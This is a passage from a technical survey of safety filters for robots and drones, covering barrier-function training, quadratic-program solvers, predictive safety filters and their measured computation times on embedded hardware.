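*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. The method passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, and computes the loss from the worst value that any state in a set could produce. A loss of zero therefore proves the network valid. But the computed sets are slightly too large, so a valid network may still have a positive loss. The program also has to split the state space repeatedly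 to enclose the network's boundary. The systems again have no free input.

A proof for a fixed controller can still be useful for a filter if the controller respects the input limits, because it then supplies at least one permitted input at each boundary point. However, the designer has to find a good controller before training the barrier function, because a poor one leads to a small safe set.

### Simulating a backup controller

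An engineer who has a backup controller, like those in model predictive shielding, needs a formula only for a small set of states in which the backup keeps the machine safe forever. Chun and colleagues build on a method that uses simulation to define a larger safe set. A state belongs to this larger set if the backup controller, starting there, keeps the machine safe for $T$ seconds and brings it into the small set by the end.

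At each step, the filter simulates the backup and obtains the predicted state $\phi_\tau(x)$ for a series of times $\tau$ up to $T$. The input $u$ must then satisfy

$$\nabla h(\phi_\tau)\cdot\frac{\partial\phi_\tau}{\partial x}\,\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\phi_\tau))$$

for each of these times, along with a similar inequality that requires the last prediction to lie in the small set. The matrix $\partial\phi_\tau/\partial x$ describes how a small change in the present state affects the prediction. Unlike model predictive shielding, this filter can correct the input gradually as the backup's margin shrinks.

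For a system with $n$ variables, the matrix has $n^2$ entries, so the filter has to integrate $n + n^2$ equations at every step. That is 156 equations for a drone with 12 variables and 10,100 for a system with 100. This takes far less computation than a grid, but the filter has to finish it within the time allowed for each step. The method assumes an accurate model, a backup controller that respects the input limits, and enough prediction times to rule out a violation between one and the next.

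The set also depends on the backup and the horizon. If a car can brake at 5 m/s² and the simulation covers two seconds, the filter excludes all speeds above 10 m/s, however far away the wall is, because the car would still be moving when the simulation ends. A four-second simulation would allow speeds up to 20 m/s but take about twice as long to compute.

Chun and colleagues therefore enlarge the small set beforehand. They use sum-of-squares optimisation to find a larger set and a polynomial controller that steers every state in it into the original set within the input limits. Under some further conditions, the larger set can itself serve as the backup set, so a simulation of the same length covers more starting states. This moves part of the computation back offline, where the optimisation includes time as an extra variable. For a 12-variable drone, it would need matrices with 105 rows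 at degree 4 and 2,380 at degree 8.

### Planning with a simpler model

Many robots have a controller that makes them follow commanded velocities. An engineer can then choose safe velocities using a model that contains only the robot's position, and leave the motors, tilt and rotation to that controller. For the drone, this reduces the model from 12 variables to three, and the distance $h$ to the nearest obstacle becomes a workable barrier function.

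The engineer must assume a limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. With $\alpha(h)=ch$, the filter subtracts $\varepsilon/c$ from the distance before it applies the barrier condition. Under this stricter condition, the commanded velocity reduces the distance at a rate of at most $ch-\varepsilon$, and the tracking error adds at most $\varepsilon$ to that rate. The distance therefore falls no faster than $ch$ and never becomes negative.

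The drone's limited thrust restricts how large the constant $c$ can be. If the drone flies straight at a wall, the commanded speed falls as the distance shrinks, and the required braking is about $c$ times the speed, as it was for the car. For a drone that flies at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², $c$ can be at most 0.5 per second. A tracking error of 0.5 m/s then requires an extra metre of clearance.

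This filter needs little computation at run time beyond the tracking controller, which the robot runs anyway. Establishing $\varepsilon$ is the difficult part. A proof would have to cover every command in every state of the full 12-variable system, which is again a verification problem with many variables. If the engineer measures the error in test flights instead, the guarantee holds only as long as the error in later manoeuvres stays within the measured value.

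### One function for many agents

A fleet of fifty drones with 12 variables each has 600 variables. To avoid finding one barrier function over all 600, developers can treat the fleet as a graph in which each drone is a node linked to the drones within its sensing range. A single neural network then computes a barrier value for each drone from the relative positions and velocities of its neighbours. The network combines the neighbours' contributions in a weighted sum, so the number of neighbours can vary, and developers can train it on a few drones and use it on many.

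Each drone has to evaluate the network and its gradient at every step, but the amount of computation depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the fleet. The method assumes that the neighbours behave as they did in training, usually because they run the same filter. The sensing range must also be long enough for the drones to react. Two drones that approach each other at 10 m/s each and brake at 5 m/s² need 20 metres between them to stop without colliding.

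Training alone gives no guarantee here either. The exact checks described above work for a small, fixed number of variables, but a drone in a crowd may have to account for ten neighbours and 132 variables. Constraints from different neighbours are also most likely to conflict in crowds denser than those in training.

### Compiling a timed rule into a distance

The rules so far forbid certain states. Rules that include a time limit usually need a barrier function that changes with time, which makes the filter depend on a clock. Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, removes the clock for rules of the form "always, for the next $\tau$ seconds". In the main example, two robots must stay at least 1 metre apart for the next 0.35 seconds, and each can move at up to 1 m/s. They can approach each other at no more than 2 m/s, so the rule is sure to hold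 if they are now at least

$$d_{\min}+2v_{\max}\tau=1+2\times1\times0.35=1.7\ \text{metres}$$

apart. The filter can then use the fixed barrier function "distance minus 1.7 metres".

Malik compared this fixed margin with a clock-based filter in simulations with random network delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. The smallest distance between the robots averaged about 0.78 metres under the clock-based filter, which breaks the rule, and about 1.5 metres with the fixed margin. In a test with 50 robots, each robot's filter handled 49 distance constraints and took less than 7 milliseconds on average. This would fit into a 20-millisecond step, although the worst case could take longer than that.

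This simplicity depends on strong assumptions. The robots in these tests have no momentum and can stop instantly, so a heavier machine would need its braking distance added to the 1.7 metres. Malik also states a general theorem for nonlinear systems, but it assumes that no permitted input can make $h$ fall faster than $\alpha(h)$. Since $\alpha(0)=0$, no permitted input could push such a system out of the safe set, so it would not need a filter. The robots don't meet this assumption, because two robots exactly 1 metre apart can still drive toward each other. The margin in the example is sound only because the speed limit justifies it directly. The method doesn't cover rules with "eventually", such as returning to a charging dock within a minute.

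## Solving the barrier-function program at every control step

Once an engineer has found a barrier function, the filter usually applies it by solving a quadratic program at every control step, an approach that *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed with cars in mind:

$$u^\star=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

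With $a = g(x)^\top\nabla h(x)$ and $b = -\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)-\alpha(h(x))$, the constraint is $a\cdot u\ge b$. The filter must find the point nearest to $u_{\text{des}}$ on the permitted side of a flat boundary.

### A formula for one constraint

With one constraint and no input limits, the filter needs no solver. If the proposed input violates the constraint, the nearest permitted input lies on the boundary, straight across from $u_{\text{des}}$, so it has the form $u_{\text{des}}+\lambda a$. Inserting this into $a\cdot u=b$ gives $\lambda$. Otherwise $\lambda$ is zero, so one formula covers both cases:

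$$u^\star=u_{\text{des}}+\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{b-a\cdot u_{\text{des}}}{\|a\|^2}\Big\}\,a.$$

If $a$ is zero, the input has no effect on $h$ at that moment, and either every input satisfies the constraint or none does.

Suppose a point is at position 8 on a line, with a wall at 10, and the input is its velocity. The barrier function is the distance to the wall, $h=10-x=2$. With a gain of 1 per second, $\alpha(h)=h$, so $a=-1$, $b=-2$ and the constraint is $-u\ge-2$. For a proposed velocity of 5, $a\cdot u_{\text{des}}$ is −5, which is 3 less than $b$, so the filter subtracts 3 from the proposed velocity and returns 2. It would leave a proposed velocity of 1 unchanged.

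The permitted speed falls as the point approaches the wall, so the point would never reach the wall if the filter updated continuously. A real filter holds each command until the next step. If the units are metres and seconds and a step lasts 20 milliseconds, the point moves 4 centimetres before the next update, which lowers the permitted speed to 1.96 m/s. If each update took more than a second, the point would reach the wall before the next one, even though its speed was safe when the filter set it.

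### Adding input limits

Motors and thrusters have limits, and cutting the formula's result down to those limits can break the safety condition. Suppose two idle thrusters have to satisfy $2u_1+u_2\ge4$ and can deliver at most 1 and 3 units of thrust, respectively. The formula gives (1.6, 0.8). Cutting the first value to 1 leaves 2 × 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, which is less than the required 4. The correct answer is (1, 2), which makes up the shortfall with the second thruster.

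Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, compute this answer directly. Their algorithm raises a single number $\lambda$ from zero and shifts each input by $\lambda a_i/w_i$, where the weight $w_i$ penalizes changes to that input. An input that reaches its limit stays there. In the example, with both weights equal to 1, the first thruster reaches its limit at $\lambda=0.5$, when $2u_1+u_2$ is 2.5. After that, only the second thruster's input increases, and the total reaches 4 at $\lambda=2$.

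Between these breakpoints the total grows linearly, so the algorithm can calculate exactly where the total meets the requirement. Each input causes at most two breakpoints, because it can leave one limit and later reach the other. So $n$ inputs cause at most $2n$ breakpoints, or at most $n$ if the proposed input is within the limits. The algorithm can also check whether a solution exists by setting every input to whichever limit helps most. Here that gives a total of 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, so the thrusters could meet a requirement of 5 but not of 6.

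The algorithm works for only one barrier constraint. Each input must have its own upper and lower limit, and the cost must be a sum of separate terms for each input. The algorithm can also handle limits on how fast an input changes, but it usually can't handle a second obstacle, because that adds another barrier constraint.

On random problems with 32 inputs, the algorithm took a median of 0.054 milliseconds in MATLAB, about a tenth as long as MATLAB's two general-purpose solvers. It passed at most 39 breakpoints, out of a theoretical maximum of 64. Autenrieb and colleagues point out that a limit on breakpoints doesn't by itself give a worst-case execution time, which also depends on the compiled program and the processor. They also describe a stricter check that classifies each problem as feasible, infeasible or unresolved, because rounding errors can make a command appear to satisfy the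 condition when it narrowly fails.

### Several constraints

With several barrier functions, the nearest permitted input may lie on one boundary or where several boundaries meet. General-purpose solvers find out which by iterating. An active-set solver guesses which constraints hold with equality, solves the resulting equations and corrects its guess. An interior-point solver approaches the answer from inside the region where the inequalities hold. With both methods, the number of iterations can vary from one control step to the next.

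A *warm start* initializes the solver with the solution from the previous control step, which is often almost right because the state has usually changed very little. But it saves little time when a new obstacle comes into view.

Engineers can also prepare the solutions offline. Once the set of constraints that hold with equality (the *active set*) is known, the best input follows from a system of linear equations. The state space therefore divides into regions, each with its own formula. For a point between walls at 0 and 10, there are three regions, in which the left wall, the right wall, or neither restricts the proposed speed. In general, $m$ constraints give up to $2^m$ regions, one for each possible active set, although many of these sets never occur.

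*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an electric motor drive that updates its voltages every 150 microseconds. The model is linear, with two currents as the state and two voltages as the inputs, and the solution has 127 regions. On a dSPACE1007 controller, finding the right region and evaluating its formula took 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on how early the engineers let the filter intervene. The worst case, calculated from all 127 regions, is 28.04 microseconds, which leaves about 122 microseconds for measuring the currents and switching the voltages.

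Listing all regions is impractical for larger problems. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) simulates three drones among 16 obstacles. The filter has nine inputs, 54 barrier constraints and 18 input limits, which gives $2^{72}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, possible active sets. With nine inputs, at most nine independent constraints can hold with equality at once, but that still leaves about $10^{11}$ sets.

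Their filter therefore keeps only the formula for the current region. At each step, it checks whether the resulting input satisfies all the other constraints and whether each active constraint is still needed to restrict the input. If either check fails, the drones have entered a new region, and the filter calls a solver to find the new set of active constraints. This happened in 112 of 2,000 steps, and calling the solver at every step took 6.74 times as long on average. In a simulated aircraft with two inputs, the active set changed in only 8 of 3,000 steps, and the filter found each new set by trying the few possible ones in turn.

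Like the verification-guided shields of Corsi and colleagues, this *event-triggered* filter lowers the average time but slightly raises the maximum. If every solver call took the same time, a step with both a check and a call would take about 9 percent longer than one with the solver alone, based on the drone figures. The formula also assumes that a permitted input always exists and that the active constraints are independent.

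A shorter average solve time is most useful during training, when a late answer delays the computation but endangers nobody. Mestres and colleagues trained an agent in 4,096 simulated environments at once, with a filter in each. If each program took 0.3 milliseconds, solving them one after another would take 1.2 seconds per step. The event-triggered filter shortened training considerably, and the saving grew with the number of obstacles.

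### Why the slowest step matters

If the solver finishes late, a moving machine keeps following its old command. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 20 centimetres during each 20-millisecond step that its filter misses. Slow steps may also come when a delay is most dangerous. An event-triggered filter runs its solver when the active constraints change, which often happens near an obstacle. In tests by Autenrieb and colleagues, MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven of 1,920 solvable problems, and in all seven the inputs could barely satisfy the safety condition.

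Most solvers let the user cap the number of iterations. This limits the solving time, but if the solver stops before it converges, its solution may violate the safety condition. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls such a cap a "cheating" way to guarantee the execution time. Active-set solvers can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case. The interior-point solvers in common use usually need fewer than 50 iterations, but nobody has proved that they always converge.

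The solver that Wu and colleagues propose always performs exactly

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big((n+1)/\epsilon\big)}{-\ln\big(1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}\big)}\right\rceil$$

iterations, where $n$ is the number of constraints, including a lower limit for each variable, and $\epsilon$ is the required accuracy. For $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, this gives 115 iterations for 9 constraints and 436 for 99. The number doesn't depend on the state of the machine, so an easy step takes as many iterations as a hard one.

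Wu and colleagues tested their solver on a cruise control program with two variables, using a desktop computer with an Apple M4 processor. It took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008, while MATLAB's active-set solver averaged 0.297 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.252. They certify that their solver takes less than 0.075 milliseconds on this computer, but their proof covers only the number of iterations. The time comes from measurements, and other software and slow memory access can still delay a calculation on a desktop computer.

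Mestres and colleagues note that an engineer who puts a solver into a flight control loop must also get it certified for every possible flight scenario. A fixed formula or a short, bounded algorithm is easier to analyse.

### When no input is permitted

Even a fast solver can't find a valid input if the constraints contradict one another. Suppose a second object, at position 7, moves at 4 m/s toward the point at 8. The barrier condition for this object requires the point to move away at 3 m/s or more, but the wall's condition limits it to 2 m/s, so no input satisfies both. If the object keeps coming, it will pin the point against the wall within 0.75 seconds, whatever the filter does.

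In other cases the program has no solution although the machine could still avoid a collision. Wu and colleagues simulated a car that approaches a slower one and must stay at least 10 metres behind it. The program became infeasible when they reduced the maximum braking from 0.4 to 0.375 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 3.7 m/s². With their settings, the filter first intervenes when the car is about 20 metres from the minimum gap and closing at about 10 m/s. Steady braking at 2.5 m/s² from there would be enough. The program becomes infeasible because the chosen barrier function lets the car brake gently at first and then requires up to about 3.7 m/s².

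One remedy is to add a constraint that prevents such situations. In *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) enforce this constraint with its own barrier function to keep the program feasible under tight input limits. In effect, the constraint excludes states from which the filter would later have no permitted input. They demonstrate the method on cruise control.

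Where this isn't possible, the filter needs a fallback. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) simulates a drone that follows its original command, reduced to fit the acceleration limits, when the program has no solution. This keeps the motors within their range but doesn't account for the obstacle, so it doesn't guarantee that the drone avoids a collision. For a single barrier function, a better fallback is the input from Autenrieb and colleagues' feasibility test, which sets every actuator to the limit that helps most. This input still violates the barrier condition, but by as little as possible. When several constraints conflict, an input that helps avoid one obstacle may steer the machine into another.

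Many designers instead use *slack variables*, which let the program violate a constraint in exchange for a large penalty. If every conflicting constraint has a slack variable, the program always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. A filter that reports infeasibility can hand over to a backup controller, provided the solver detects the infeasibility in time. In tests on random infeasible programs, the solver by Wu and colleagues detected every one, while the widely used solver OSQP missed some even when allowed 500,000 iterations.

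### Sensing and evaluating the barrier function

Before the solver can start, the filter has to locate the obstacles and evaluate the barrier function. Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, measured how long these calculations take on a small drone. Its VOXL2 mini board serves as both onboard computer and flight controller. A depth camera supplies up to 100 obstacle points, 15 times a second, and each point has its own barrier function $h_i$. To avoid a program with 100 constraints, they merge these functions into one. In its basic form, the merged function is

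$$h=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\kappa h_i}.$$

The merged function is never larger than the smallest $h_i$ and at most $\ln(n)/\kappa$ below it, so when $\kappa$ is large, merging makes the filter only slightly more cautious. With only one constraint left, the filter can use the formula from the beginning of this section. However, Mestres and colleagues warn that merging does not generally guarantee that a permitted input exists.

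Evaluating the merged function and applying the formula took 50 microseconds on average with 25 points and 400 microseconds with 200. The formula takes the same few operations however many points there are, so evaluating the merged function accounts for nearly all of the increase. Misyats and colleagues also tested a version with two more constraints, which keep the drone from flying toward places its camera can't see. This version needs a solver, which took 2 milliseconds on average, with spikes of up to 2.5 milliseconds when the drone had to violate one of the camera constraints.

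A learned barrier function can take even longer. For a simulated car, Wabersich and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network with two layers of 2,048 neurons and evaluated it for 128 possible steering commands. This took 5.47 milliseconds per step without a solver, only slightly less than the 5.95 milliseconds for the exact version, which plans 80 steps ahead.

The table compares the time each filter needs with its step budget. The pendulum chain, another simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, has ten state variables and a program with 55 variables.

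| Filter | Hardware | Inputs | Constraints | Computing time | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor drive | dSPACE1007 | 2 | 127 regions | 0.028 ms, calculated worst case | 0.15 ms |
| Small drone, merged barrier | VOXL2 mini | 3 | 1, from 200 points | 0.4 ms, average | 10 ms |
| Small drone, camera constraints | VOXL2 mini | 3 | 3 | 2 ms, average; 2.5 ms, spikes | 10 ms |
| Chain of five pendulums | not given | 5 | safe set with 50 generators | 3.4 ms, average | 100 ms |

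None of these filters used more than a quarter of its control step. The drone's camera causes much more delay than its solver, because a new image arrives only every 67 milliseconds. At 2.75 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, the drone flies 18 centimetres between two images, but only 7 millimetres during the slowest solver call.

The flights also show what can go wrong even when the solver is fast enough. In one, an operator tried to steer the drone into obstacles in a hallway. The filter prevented any collision, but the barrier function briefly became negative several times. Misyats and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that suddenly came into view, noisy measurements, and a drone that didn't follow its commanded acceleration exactly. Their program also doesn't limit acceleration, so it can command more thrust than the motors can deliver.

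*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports flights with a more detailed drone model. The filter and the controller that proposes the inputs both ran every 4 milliseconds (250 times a second) on a Jetson Orin NX, a small but powerful onboard computer. The drone flew around nine obstacles, but an external motion-capture system supplied its position 240 times a second. A drone that must locate itself and detect obstacles with its own sensors has more to compute and less accurate information.

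For a single machine with up to a few dozen constraints, solve time is therefore seldom the main obstacle. It matters more on very fast systems, on slow processors and in training with thousands of simulations. Misyats and colleagues adapted their solver to compile for the microcontrollers in common flight controllers, but their timings come from the faster VOXL2 mini. Among the filters in the table, only the one for the motor drive has a worst-case bound on solve time for the hardware that runs it, and its model has just two state variables. For the others, engineers would still have to establish how long the slowest step can take, and would also need a barrier function whose constraint the machine can satisfy within its input limits.

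## Predictive safety filters and the cost of planning at every step

A predictive safety filter plans a short trajectory into a small safe set at every control step, so it doesn't need a barrier function for the whole region where the machine operates. Planning the trajectory means solving a much larger optimization problem than a filter based on a barrier function does.

### The planning problem

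Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, define the filter by an optimisation over $N$ steps. In its basic form, the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\ \ x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\ \ x_i\in\mathcal X,\ \ u_i\in\mathcal U,\ \ x_N\in\mathcal S_f.$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and inputs, and $\mathcal S_f$ is the *terminal set*. The objective includes only the first input, so the rest of the plan only has to satisfy the constraints. The filter applies $u_0$ and plans again at the next step.

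A known controller must be able to keep the machine safe indefinitely from every state in the terminal set. For a car driving toward a wall, the terminal set can be all states in which the car is stopped before the wall. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², a plan of 20 steps of 0.1 seconds can stop it from speeds up to 10 m/s, the same limit as for a two-second simulation of a backup controller. A one-step plan could stop it only from speeds up to 0.5 m/s. A longer horizon therefore enlarges the protected region without changing the terminal set.

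### The previous plan as a fallback

Suppose the filter has found a plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and applied $u_0$. If the model is exact, the machine is now in the predicted state $x_1$, and the remaining inputs $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ still lead to the terminal set without a violation. If the terminal controller keeps the machine inside that set, the filter can append one input from that controller to make the plan $N$ steps long again. Under these conditions, a filter that starts with a valid plan has one at every later step, whatever inputs are proposed.

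Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal controllers that leave the terminal set, provided they never violate a constraint. The extended plan may then end outside the set. If the filter finds no plan of full length, it shortens the horizon one step at a time, and the terminal controller takes over when the horizon reaches zero.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The terminal set contained only slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the pendulum needs no input to stay safe. With a horizon of 20 steps, a learning agent reached the upright position after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, without breaking the limit. The upright position is far outside the terminal set, so the filter could allow it only because there was a safe way back down.

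### Computation per solver iteration

A solver improves the plan in iterations and spends most of each one solving linear equations. These equations link each step of the plan only to its neighbours, so the solver can work through the plan one step at a time. For a machine with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, each step involves a block of equations in $n+m$ variables. Solving a block takes time proportional to the cube of its size, so one iteration over a plan of $N$ steps takes time roughly proportional to $N(n+m)^3$.

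A dense method first uses the model to express all future states in terms of the inputs. This leaves only $Nm$ unknowns, but each one is linked to all the others, so an iteration takes about $(Nm)^3$ units. The table compares the two methods for a drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs.

| Steps planned | Step by step | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 81,920 | 512,000 |
| 60 | 245,760 | 13,824,000 |

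These units leave out constant factors. If a 168 MHz microcontroller handled one unit per clock cycle, 20 iterations with a 20-step plan would take about 10 milliseconds with the step-by-step method and 61 milliseconds with the dense method. At 50 commands a second, the filter has 20 milliseconds per command, so only the step-by-step method would finish in time.

If the model is linear and doesn't change, the solver can do much of this work before the flight. *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that stores matrices computed in advance, so the main part of each iteration grows quadratically rather than cubically with the number of variables. For the 20-step plan, $N(n+m)^2$ is only 5,120 units. A dense solver can also prepare its matrices offline, so the table doesn't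 show which method is faster on a given machine. For very small systems, engineers can avoid online planning by using precomputed formulas, as Wabersich and colleagues did for their motor drive.

### Nonlinear dynamics, obstacles and disturbances

With nonlinear dynamics, the equations depend on the trajectory, so stored matrices are no longer exact. The solver has to linearize the model along the current plan, solve a quadratic program, and repeat with the improved plan. It may need many rounds, and it may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

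One compromise is to update the linear model less often. *Tiny Learning-Based MPC for Multirotors* (2024) describes a small drone with an added 600 MHz processor and a partly learned model. The processor recomputes the linear approximation 10 times a second and solves the planning problem 100 times a second, so it uses each approximation for ten control steps.

Obstacles make the problem harder because a plan can pass each one on either side. Nine obstacles allow up to 512 combinations, and a solver usually only improves the route it started with. Each obstacle also adds a constraint at every step of the plan, so nine obstacles add 450 constraints to a 50-step plan.

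Disturbances and model errors mean that the machine doesn't arrive exactly where the plan predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits by a share that grows along the plan:

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tightening after one step, and $\rho$, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. For the pendulum, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, so the limits shrink by 2 percent after one step and 38 percent after 20. After 58 steps, no permitted states would be left.

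The tightening adds hardly any computation, but it makes the filter more cautious and limits the useful length of the horizon. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, and only if the model error is small enough for the tightening. For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these values by simulating random cases. An alternative is to enclose all possible trajectories in sets.

### Measured times on real machines

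Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested a filter on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car. The filter kept the car on the track when a driver deliberately swerved toward the walls. To plan 0.75 seconds ahead at 80 steps a second, the solver performed only one round of linearisation and optimisation per step. Tearle and colleagues also used slack variables for the track limits and the terminal set. Both choices weaken the guarantee. The terminal set also weakens it because they designed the set for stretches of constant curvature, although they searched it for violations from 1,000 random starting points and found none.

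Their objective also penalises abrupt input changes, as does the version for miniature cars in the *Chronos and CRS* (2022) software framework. The penalty makes the steering smoother, but it may also cause the filter to slightly alter inputs that were already safe.

*Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that chooses where a four-legged robot puts its feet. Increasing the planning horizon by a third, from six steps to eight, doubled the computing time. Planning can be this slow because a separate controller keeps the robot balanced while the filter plans.

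Several groups have used the Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone with a 168 MHz microcontroller. Mahajan and colleagues ran a predictive filter on it. The proposed commands would have carried the drone 1.2 metres to either side, and the filter made it stop and hover at the limit of 0.6 metres. They describe limits on states and inputs but no terminal set, and they use a model linearised around hovering, so the argument about the previous plan doesn't establish safety here. *TinyMPC* (2023) and *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC...* (Wikner, Arnström and Axehill, 2026) report tests of controllers that follow a given path instead of filtering another controller's commands. These controllers solve programs of the same form with a different objective, so their solve times are still informative about filters.

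| Source | Machine and computer | Steps planned | Step budget | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearle and colleagues | miniature car, laptop | 60 | 12.5 ms | one round |
| *Shield-Loco* | four-legged robot, external PC | 6 or 8 | separate from balance control | about 200 or 400 ms |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Crazyflie, microcontroller | 20 | 20 ms | at most 20 iterations |
| *TinyMPC* | Crazyflie, microcontroller | 15 | 2 ms | at most 7 iterations |
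| Wikner and colleagues | Crazyflie, microcontroller | 15 | 2 ms | time certified for selected states |

Wikner and colleagues used a dense formulation, and their solver was faster than TinyMPC's on the flights they examined. They also estimated their solver's worst-case execution time before flight. With a linear model, the states divide into finitely many regions, and the solver goes through the same sequence of steps for every state in a region. They ran one problem from each region on the microcontroller and used the longest time as the estimate.

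The resulting limit covers only the region of states they selected from a recorded flight, with some margin. They also relaxed some formal conditions because the drone's operating system runs other tasks. Their program constrained only the inputs, and adding position constraints would generally increase the number of regions to check.

Nonlinear planning can also be fast enough on a suitable computer. *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) reports solve times averaging 0.31 milliseconds, with a maximum of 3.78 milliseconds, during a real flight that allowed 20 milliseconds per step. The slowest solve took 12 times as long as the average, and another flight could produce a slower one.

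Calculation times measured on a laptop are a poor guide to times on a small processor. In *Lightweight Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Attitude Synchronization* (2026), the same calculations took about 40 times as long on a 600 MHz microcontroller as on a laptop. At that ratio, a calculation that fills the race car's 12.5 milliseconds would take half a second. Memory can also limit the horizon. One solver ran out of memory when planning more than 15 steps ahead, and only one of those tested could plan more than 20.

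Grillo and Plancher (2026) report in *AccelMPC* that existing solvers on the Crazyflie drone's microcontroller complete only one or two iterations per step at 1,000 steps a second. They moved the solver to a six-gram board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. It solved the problems up to 15.6 times as fast, and a 35-gram drone used it to avoid a moving obstacle. The solver always performs the same number of iterations, so its running time is predictable, but it may not have converged when it stops.

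### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Mahajan and colleagues measured how stopping a solver early affects constraint violations. They simulated a rocket landing with a 16-step plan and limited each solver to the number of iterations it could finish in time on a 600 MHz microcontroller. With 20 milliseconds per step, their solver could perform 444 iterations, and the total constraint violation was 0.01. The general-purpose solver ECOS could perform only three, and its violation was 133. With 2 milliseconds per step, their solver's violation rose to 4.43.

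A filter can stop its solver at any time if it checks the result before using it. It simulates the new plan and checks that every state and input is permitted and that the last state lies in the terminal set. If so, it applies the first input and stores the rest. Otherwise, it uses the next input from the stored plan. For a 20-step plan, the check needs only 20 evaluations of the model. A valid plan doesn't have to be optimal, because a poor one only changes the proposed input more than necessary.

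The same check lets the filter skip the solver when the proposed input is clearly safe. The filter simulates that input followed by a backup controller, much as model predictive shielding does, and accepts the input if the result is a valid plan. This keeps the guarantee and, as with the event-triggered filter, shortens the average step but not the slowest one. If the check fails and the solver finishes late, the filter can still use the stored plan.

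This argument requires an exact model. Disturbances can push the machine off its planned path, and the stored inputs may no longer be safe from its actual position. Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof uses a tracking controller to correct this deviation, but their filter never runs that controller because it solves the shorter planning problem instead. A filter that relies on stored inputs when the solver is late would therefore need to run such a controller, with margins large enough to cover the errors that remain.

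### Replacing the solver with a network

The most direct shortcut is to train a neural network to copy the filter's output. But *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* points out that this output can be discontinuous and may not be unique. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left or right may be equally good, and a network that averages the two would steer into the obstacle.

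The filter in *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) can return the machine to the safe set after an unexpected violation, but it must solve two planning problems at every step. The first lets the plan violate its limits and computes the smallest penalty for doing so, which is zero in the safe set and positive outside it. The second finds the input closest to the proposed one. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method by training a network to predict the penalty. The filter then needs to look only one step ahead, so its computation no longer depends on the horizon.

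The later version of this method replaces both problems with much smaller ones. In a simulation of a race car with five state variables among nine obstacles, the original method planned 50 steps ahead and took 500 milliseconds on average. With the network, the filter took 0.26 milliseconds to approve a safe input and 37 milliseconds to replace an unsafe one. The car's control step is 20 milliseconds, so the filter would still be too slow when it has to intervene.

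The savings also require a lot of offline work. Collecting about 12 million training samples took 20 hours on 48 processor cores, collecting validation data took another 16 hours, and training took 2.2 hours. The guarantee is also weaker. If the network's error and the disturbances are small enough, the car returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there, but it may leave the safe set itself. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the largest error, which can't be determined from an average over test samples.

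Larger systems make this error even harder to measure. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes tests of a learned filter on a full-size car. Computing the exact safe set was intractable, so a larger network with more training served as the reference.

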